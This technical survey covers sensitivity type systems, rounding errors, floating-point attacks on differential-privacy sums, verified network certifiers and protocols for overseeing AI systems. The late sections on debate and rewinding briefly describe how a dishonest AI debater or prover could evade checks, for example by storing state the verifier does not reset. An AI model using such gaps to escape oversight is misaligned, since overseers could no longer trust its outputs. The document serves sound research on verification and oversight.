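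Neither tool certifies anything at 16-bit precision. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, n · u is 1.5 at this precision, so the bound on the rounding error can exceed the result itself. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. Modelling this more accurate arithmetic is future work.

### Rounding errors in types

*Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) presents a type system with a built-in rule for composing errors. Its language, NumFuzz, extends Fuzz with a type M[u] num for computations that return a number within u of the exact result. If one step has error e₁ and the next is L-sensitive with error e₂, the two together have error L · e₁ + e₂.

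Their main metric measures relative error. The distance between x and y is the absolute value of ln(x/y), so a 1% error counts as about 0.01 whatever the size of the number. Squaring has no finite sensitivity for ordinary distance, but it is 2-sensitive for this one, because ln(x²/y²) = 2 · ln(x/y). A program that squares a number and rounds the result therefore has the type

!2 num ⊸ M[u] num.

Running it twice gives the fourth power, with an error of at most 2u + u = 3u. Suppose the computer keeps three decimal digits and the input is 1.23:

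| Step | Exact result of the step | After rounding | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1.23 | 1.5129 | 1.51 | 0.00192 |
| Square 1.51 | 2.2801 | 2.28 | 0.00004 |

The second squaring doubles the first error to 0.00384, and the second rounding adds 0.00004, for a total of 0.00388. This matches the distance between 2.28 and the true fourth power, which is about 2.2889.

The 2 in the type describes the exact function, not the program that rounds. Kellison and Hsu prove that the exact and rounded results differ by at most the error in the type. Their prototype infers error bounds competitive with those of existing tools, and it often runs much faster.

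The relative metric does not suit most neural networks, because it compares only nonzero numbers with the same sign, and ReLU often returns exactly zero. Subtraction is a particular problem because it can turn a small relative change into a large one. Raising x from 1.001 to 1.002 changes x by about 0.1% but doubles x − 1. Networks subtract constantly because they have negative weights. NumFuzz can use other metrics, and Murray's bound follows the same rule with ordinary L2 distance.

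### Sums in privacy libraries

Privacy software shows how much damage such errors can do in deployed code. In exact arithmetic, if every record is a number between 0 and U, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most U. The libraries that Casacuberta and colleagues studied scaled their noise to this ideal sensitivity. They found several ways in which the sum that actually runs can be far more sensitive:

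- **Overflow.** Computer integers usually wrap around to the smallest value when they pass the largest. With 64-bit integers and about 131,000 records, changing one record by 1 can move the sum from one end of the range to the other. That is more than 65,000 times the ideal sensitivity.
- **Rounding.** Suppose a computer keeps three digits and the total so far is 100. Adding 0.4 leaves it at 100, while adding 0.6 gives 101, so a difference of 0.2 between two records becomes a difference of 1. For a fixed number of records n, one such rounding can multiply the sensitivity by n − 1.
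- **Order.** In the 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. If a dataset contains 16,777,216 ones and 8,388,608 twos, adding the ones first gives 33,554,432, but adding the twos first gives half that. The two orders contain the same records, so under the usual definition they are at distance 0.

Stopping at the largest or smallest representable value keeps an overflowing result from wrapping around, but it makes the result depend on the order of the records when they include both positive and negative numbers.

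Shorter number formats make rounding worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, a rounding construction by Casacuberta and colleagues doubles the sensitivity of a sum of only 32 records if the running total is also stored in bfloat16. Private training also relies on summation, because it adds noise to a sum of clipped gradients.

Casacuberta and colleagues ran a supposedly private sum on two datasets that differed in one record, and identified the right dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. A correct mechanism with ε = 0.5 would limit any test to about 62% accuracy. Their datasets were contrived, but an analyst who can choose a function to apply to each record can turn a realistic dataset into one like these. Their fixes include limiting the number of records, shuffling them, and converting the numbers to integers before adding.

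The same errors would make the type signature of Fuzz's built-in sum wrong, so a checker that relies on it would accept a program whose computed sum overflows or has a large rounding error.

### Programs that change their variables

In Fuzz a variable keeps its value, so a statement about its sensitivity stays true. Most deployed code instead updates variables in place, for example by adding each day's figure to a running total, so the total's sensitivity changes with every update.

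*Forte* (Abuah, 2026) presents a sensitivity type system for such programs in Rust. A function's signature gives the sensitivity of each variable before and after the call. Suppose a helper function sums numbers between lo and hi from one dataset and adds the result to a running total. If the datasets have fixed sizes, each call raises the total's sensitivity to its dataset by hi − lo. For a loop that makes n such calls on the same source, the checker can infer a sensitivity bound of n · (hi − lo).

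Composition can be unsound when two names refer to the same place in memory. For example, a function might take p and q, add q to p and leave q unchanged. If p and q are both 1-sensitive before the call, the function's signature gives p a sensitivity of 2 and q a sensitivity of 1 afterwards. But if both names refer to one variable x, which is 5 in one run and 6 in another, the call changes x to 10 and 12. The two values now differ by 2, while the signature for q still gives x a sensitivity of 1.

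Rust prevents this by letting a function change a caller's variable only through an exclusive borrow, a temporary right to use the variable while no other name can reach it. The compiler rejects a call that exclusively borrows x twice. Abuah proved metric preservation for a small core language and showed that the theorem fails without exclusive borrows. The program verifier Verus checked the counterexample and, for programs on single numbers, the proof.

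Abuah also surveyed OpenDP, an open-source privacy library written in Rust. Each data transformation in OpenDP comes with a stability map, code that converts a distance between inputs into a bound on the distance between outputs. The library has 109 handwritten proof documents, but they cover only 14 of the 68 stability maps and none of those for bounded sums.

A bound can be correct even if it has not been proved. Abuah rewrote parts of five families of OpenDP transformations, and the constants that Forte checked matched OpenDP's once the units were converted. Forte also rejected deliberate mistakes, such as a sensitivity of 15,624 where the correct value was 15,625. It checked all 64 functions in the library in 0.41 seconds.

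However, Forte would accept the sums that Casacuberta and colleagues showed to be vulnerable, because it assumes exact arithmetic and their attacks exploit overflow, rounding and order. Abuah instead attributes much of the underestimation of sensitivity in privacy libraries to confusion over metrics. Forte also excludes branches that depend on private data. Its types can't express square roots, so it can't state the general L2 bounds that neural networks need.

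### One definition for running and proving

A correct certificate is useless if it describes a different network from the one that runs. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and analyse it with a separate tool. A wrong padding rule at the edges of an image, or a wrong attention mask, can change the network without causing an error message.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean. Programmers write models in a style similar to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and TorchLean turns each model into a graph of basic operations with precise meanings. The same graph can run on exact real numbers for proofs, on a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, or on intervals for robustness bounds. Outside tools can propose bounds, but a bound counts as proved only after Lean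 has checked it against the graph.

In a test on 30 MNIST robustness problems, TorchLean's interval analysis proved none, and its more precise linear bounds proved 6. An outside tool found bounds that would settle 13. The Lean checks in this test used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose behavior can't be proved in Lean, so these results rely on an unproved assumption about the hardware.

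Precise arithmetic is also slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. TorchLean can call GPU code for speed, but the proofs do not cover that code. George and colleagues explicitly assume that the GPU code agrees with the graph, which they can test but have not proved.

### What each approach takes on trust

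All of these approaches assume that the user chooses a suitable metric and that the compiler and proof tools work correctly. The table lists the main additional assumptions.

| Approach | What has a proof | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz | the typing rules | every built-in signature; exact arithmetic |
| Verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues | the code that computes norms and certifies outputs | exact arithmetic in the network; a few standard facts about norms |
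| Murray's certifier | the rounding limits and the method for computing norms | the Python program that implements them; standard rounding of every operation; ten standard axioms about norms |
| NumFuzz, by Kellison and Hsu | the error bound of every typed program | the rounding model for basic operations; no overflow or underflow, unless the program uses an extension; the prototype checker |
| Forte, by Abuah | the typing rules, partly by machine; the signatures of basic operations without randomness | exact arithmetic; the code of those operations; the user's description of the data; the noise generator |
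| TorchLean, by George and colleagues | properties of the shared graph that Lean has checked | GPU code and built-in floating-point arithmetic; the conversion of imported models; some outside numerical libraries |

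## Pipelines of several components

Many systems feed their output back into their input. A self-driving car photographs the road, steers, and photographs the road again from its new position. The same components run thousands of times, so a product bound for the whole journey would have thousands of factors.

### Feedback loops

Suppose one round of a loop is s-sensitive and adds an error of at most e. If the system is a distance d from where it should be, it is at most s · d + e away after the next round. Starting with no error, the total after n rounds is at most

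e · (1 + s + s² + … + s^(n−1)).

For an error of 0.01 per round, this gives:

| Rounds | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 455 |

If s is below 1, each step shrinks the error carried over from earlier steps, so the total never exceeds e/(1 − s), which is 0.05 for e = 0.01 and s = 0.8. If s is above 1, the bound eventually grows too large to be useful, however small e is.

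Whether s is below 1 can depend on the metric. Suppose each round replaces x with 0.5x + y and y with 0.5y. The L2 sensitivity of a round is about 1.21, which gives an error bound of about 2 after 20 rounds, but the actual errors never exceed 0.06 in x and 0.02 in y. A better metric multiplies the difference in x by 0.25 and takes the larger of the result and the difference in y. Fuzz can express this metric as the type !0.25 R & R, and its rules then give each round a sensitivity of 0.75. The total error is at most 0.04 in this metric, which means at most 0.16 in x and 0.04 in y. The programmer has to find the metric, but the checker can verify the resulting sensitivity.

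### Steering from camera images

A camera complicates the loop because a network that estimates the car's position from an image is reliable only near the positions in its training data. The controller therefore has to keep the car near those positions, which it can do only if the estimates are good.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, break this circle with two bounds. If the network's error is at most c at the training positions and grows by at most S per unit of distance from them, then

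error ≤ c + S · deviation,

where the deviation is the distance to the nearest training position. The controller's design gives a bound in the other direction:

deviation ≤ a + b · error,

where a covers outside disturbances and b measures how strongly the controller reacts to wrong estimates. Substituting one into the other gives a finite limit if b · S is below 1:

deviation ≤ (a + b · c) / (1 − b · S).

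Suppose a = 0.1, c = 0.05, S = 0.4 and b = 2. The deviation is then at most 0.2/0.2 = 1. This is consistent, because a deviation of 1 allows an error of 0.45, which allows a deviation of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The error bound is local, so it must hold out to a distance of at least 1. With b = 3, b · S would be 1.2, and these bounds would not limit the deviation.

S describes how the error changes as the car moves, so it covers only images that the camera would really take. Because the proof uses S instead of the network's sensitivity to individual pixels, it avoids the enormous product bounds of ordinary networks, but its guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters the image.

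Dean and colleagues assume that the car's dynamics are linear and known, and that the image depends only on the car's state. They estimate S by sampling positions around each training point and taking the steepest slope they find, Ŝ. Because sampling can miss the steepest point, they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ · (1 + h/τ) + L · h/τ.

Here h is the spacing of the samples, τ is a minimum distance between the training point and the place where the slope is steepest, and L is the sensitivity of the error function. With Ŝ = 0.3, L = 1 and h/τ = 0.05, S is at most 0.365. But τ and L are assumptions about the network and the camera, so the guarantee depends on those assumptions being correct.

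The number of samples depends on the dimension of the car's state, not on the number of pixels. A grid with 10 steps per dimension needs 100 points for two dimensions and a million for six. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) extends the analysis to noisy training labels and shows that a robust guarantee requires a limit on the error at every point. A low average error isn't enough, because the loop could steer the car to the few positions where the network is badly wrong. The number of samples again grows exponentially with the dimension.

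Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that estimators tuned to minimize average error on the training data tend to do poorly when the sensor's noise differs from that seen in training. More varied training data make the system more robust but less accurate under normal conditions.

### Networks followed by logical rules

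Other pipelines use hand-written rules to correct the networks' outputs. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies systems in which several networks each estimate the probability of a statement, such as "this is a cat" or "this is an animal". A reasoning component then combines the estimates using rules such as "every cat is an animal".

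Suppose the networks give "cat" a probability of p₁ and "animal" a probability of p₂. In a simple version of the reasoning step, "not a cat" has weight 1 − p₁, and "cat" has weight

p₁ · (p₂ + 0.1 · (1 − p₂)),

so a cat that is not an animal keeps only a tenth of its weight. Dividing the weight of "cat" by the total gives its final probability. For a picture without a cat, an attack might change the estimates as follows:

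| Situation | p₁ (cat) | p₂ (animal) | Final probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Only the cat network fooled | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Animal network slightly affected too | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Both networks fooled | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The final probability rises with both estimates, so its worst case occurs when both are as high as possible. If a certificate shows that no small change to the image can raise p₁ above 0.7 or p₂ above 0.3, the final probability stays below one half. The pipeline is then robust at this image even though the cat network alone is not.

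Yang and colleagues' end-to-end bound has this structure. They assume that another method, such as randomized smoothing, limits how far each network's probability can move, and they compute the worst case of the reasoning step within those limits. This can take a lot of computation, because 30 yes/no statements already have about a billion combinations of truth values. They prove that certifying the reasoning step is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They can certify certain kinds of rule systems efficiently if there is an efficient way to compute the probabilities.

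On a set of primate pictures, certified robustness exceeded 50% when an attacker could target half of the networks with L2 changes of up to 0.5. For extracting facts from stock news, it was close to 100% with every network under attack. However, the news result limits changes to each network's confidence, not to the text. The primate result assumes the other half of the networks are unaffected, but changing a shared image would change the input of all of them.

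### Does the cost of testing grow exponentially with depth?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, is much more pessimistic about pipelines. The argument concerns calibration. When a calibrated model states a confidence of 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. The calibration gap at each confidence level is the model's accuracy at that level minus its confidence. An auditor wants to measure the average size of this gap to within δ.

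According to Wang, this takes on the order of Lε/δ³ labelled examples, where ε is the model's error rate and L is the maximum rate at which the gap changes with confidence. L matters because the auditor has to group answers with similar confidence. If the gap changes quickly, the groups have to be narrower, so each contains fewer answers.

For a pipeline of K components with the same constant L, Wang multiplies the constants and concludes that the number of examples needed to verify the pipeline grows as L^K. With L = 2, an agent that takes 10 steps would need 1,024 times as many examples as a single step. Retrieval and tool use are discontinuous, so Wang assigns them an infinite L and concludes that no number of examples is enough to verify a pipeline that includes them.

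The proof doesn't support these conclusions. It shows only that the slope for the whole system is at most the product of the components' constants plus one. An upper limit on the slope can't show that many examples are necessary, because the true slope may be far smaller. Suppose a stage leaves confidences up to 0.5 unchanged and turns any higher confidence x into 1.5 − 2x, or into 0 if that is negative. This stage is 2-sensitive, but its output never exceeds 0.5, so adding nine more copies has no effect. The ten stages together are still 2-sensitive, although the product of their constants is 1,024.

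The proof also relies on a theorem about how many examples are *sufficient*. Wang has a separate theorem about how many are necessary, but it applies to the worst calibration gap with a given slope, so using it here would require showing that a pipeline of K components can produce such a gap. This may be possible, since functions that repeatedly fold their input can reach a slope of L^K, but the result would apply only to the worst pipelines.

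Assigning retrieval an infinite constant confuses the sensitivity of a single output with that of an average. A search tool's output jumps when a slightly different question brings up another document. Multiplying the components' constants therefore gives no finite bound for the pipeline unless the designer removes the jump, for example by passing on scores. But the calibration gap at 80% confidence is an average over many questions, which need not jump when the confidence changes slightly.

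An auditor can also measure how often a pipeline is wrong without knowing anything about its components. If a pipeline errs 5% of the time, 10,000 random test cases are enough to estimate its error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, however many stages it has. Such testing doesn't prove anything about rare or adversarial inputs.

Wang's experiments give little support for exponential growth. The estimated slope was 3.05 for a two-stage pipeline of language models and 1.41 for a single model. Two stages are too few to distinguish exponential growth from other kinds, and the estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.13 to 3.02 for the single model. Simulated pipelines of up to five stages did show exponential growth, but real pipelines may not behave the same way.

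Wang also claims that the slope stops mattering if the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test. That would remove the exponential factor, but this proof is also incomplete. It assumes that if the slope is limited, the calibration gap can be near zero only over a short range, but a calibration gap of zero everywhere satisfies any limit on the slope.

### Debate with an uncertain judge

Sensitivity also appears in research on how people could check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them. The aim is to check a long piece of reasoning with only a few human judgements.

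*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models reasoning as a computation of T steps that can consult an oracle, which stands for human judgement. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, one debater can write out every step, the other can point to a mistake, and the judge needs to check only that step.

Human answers vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer yes to each question with some probability. A dishonest debater could then misstate every probability by an amount too small to notice, and the errors could add up over the T steps. To prevent this, they require the computation to be K-Lipschitz in its oracle. This means that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most d on every question changes the probability that the computation outputs yes by at most K · d.

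Every computation of T steps satisfies this with K = T. To prove it, we can run the computation with each oracle, using the same random numbers in both runs. For each question, we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and an oracle's answer is yes if the number is below its probability of yes. As long as all previous answers agree, both runs reach the same question, and their answers differ with probability at most d. There are at most T questions, so the chance that any answers differ is at most T · d. The outputs can differ only if some answers do, so the probability of any given output differs by at most T · d between the runs.

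At each step of the computation, one debater states the probability of a yes, and the debaters jointly draw a random number that fixes the answer. The other debater can challenge one step, which the verifier then checks by asking human judges repeatedly. Errors much smaller than 1/K in every step are harmless, because K times such an error is still small. Detecting an error of about 1/K takes on the order of K² answers from the judges, because the precision of an average improves only with the square root of the number of answers.

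The protocol therefore saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. With K = T, it would need about T² judgements, far more than the computation. Even for small K, the constants in the published protocol are impractical, since one challenge takes about 20 million judgements when K = 1. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

### What a type system could contribute

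The K-Lipschitz condition is a sensitivity bound in which the oracle is the input. The distance between two oracles is the largest difference between their outputs on the same query, which is how Fuzz measures the distance between two functions. If statistical distance is used for random results, each call to the oracle adds 1 to the program's sensitivity. A type checker could therefore derive K as the largest number of oracle calls on any path through the program.

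This count is often much smaller than T, but it can't show that debate saves human judgements. A computation with 100 calls would get K = 100, so the protocol would need on the order of 10,000 judgements to check it. A useful type system would have to recognize when individual answers matter less. Here are some ways of combining n answers to the same question:

| Result | K | Order of judgements (K²) |
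|---|---|---|
| Yes only if all n answers are yes | n | n² |
| Majority vote, for any probability of yes | about 0.8√n | 0.64n |
| Majority vote, if each judge gives the favoured answer with probability at least 0.8 | at most about 3.3 | 11 |
| Yes with probability equal to the share of yes answers | 1 | 1 |

The majority vote shows why a local bound helps. If the judges are evenly split, a small change in their opinions can change the result, and debate saves nothing beyond a constant factor. But if they favour yes by 80% to 20%, an oracle has to move by about 0.3 before the majority is likely to change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition allows a local bound because it compares other oracles with one particular oracle.

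A type system could give the majority vote a special signature and use an averaging rule for the last row, where each answer counts for 1/n, so the n uses add up to 1. But the computation would have to be a formal program. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a plan in ordinary English for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. The plan includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Someone would have to translate it into code before a checker could bound its sensitivity to judgements about each study.

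### Checking a single AI system

Debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes that assumption by having the verifier directly question a single system, the prover. It also drops the K-Lipschitz condition. Its main protocols instead require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

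This condition resembles a certified radius, with the share of changed answers as the distance. It allows any change to a few answers, whereas the K-Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small changes in the probabilities of all of them. Suppose 80 out of 101 people say yes. The majority vote stays the same if up to 29 people change their answers, so it is robust at this input for ε up to about 0.29. The result of a rule that requires all 101 to agree can change when a single answer changes.

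If a computation is robust, a verifier can rely on spot checks. The prover commits to a full list of answers and proves that they lead to the claimed output. Because the computation is robust, the output can be wrong only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are false. Checking 2/ε random answers then misses all the false ones with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 0.05, this takes 40 checks, however long the computation is. Some robustness condition is necessary, because if the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

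Another protocol by Chen and colleagues needs only one oracle query and does not require robustness. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can meet this condition after a standard conversion, but it is a strong assumption for human judgement.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness condition but requires it only for the given input. The verifier saves the AI system's state and restores it before each question, so the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

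In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier checked computations with up to 67 million oracle calls. It needed a median of about 76 calls and had at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of accepting a wrong output. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long as running the computation directly, not counting a one-time preparation step. Random spot checks alone would give that level of confidence with 76 calls only if ε were about 0.3, so the low number of calls probably depends on computations that tolerate many wrong answers.

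Existing sensitivity type systems fit this condition well, because Fuzz already measures the distance between databases by the number of records that differ. If the records are human answers, the number of yes answers is 1-sensitive. Suppose the prover claims 80 yes answers and a majority requires 51. If the true result is no, at least 30 of the claimed answers must be false. The sensitivity bound and the claimed margin thus guarantee that a wrong result involves enough false answers for spot checks to find, without a separate assumption that the computation is robust. This simple version works only if the questions are fixed in advance, since a changed answer could otherwise change later questions.

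### ARIA's projects

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on types for programs of this kind through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. One active project is "Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs", led by Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at the University of Kent. Modal types attach extra information to ordinary types, as Fuzz does with its scaling operator !r. A modal type system could in principle derive bounds such as K for random programs that pass functions to other functions. ARIA's project list includes no results, so it doesn't show whether the project has produced such a system.

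Other related active projects include one at the University of Pisa on metrics for composed systems and one led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey on a logic for verified machine learning.

According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis as revised in May 2026, the programme's original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. Faster AI progress led ARIA to move £18 million from fine-tuning models to formal verification tools. ARIA also came to see timely international agreement as less likely, so it now aims to make society more resilient.

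Under the new plan, large numbers of AI agents will write mathematical models, specifications and proofs, which a small trusted program will then check. The first application is cybersecurity, and a later goal is physical systems with neural controllers, such as power grids. For these, Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that does not increase as the system runs. In a loop with sensitivity 0.8, the distance from the target state is such a function, since it shrinks by at least a fifth in every round without new errors. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
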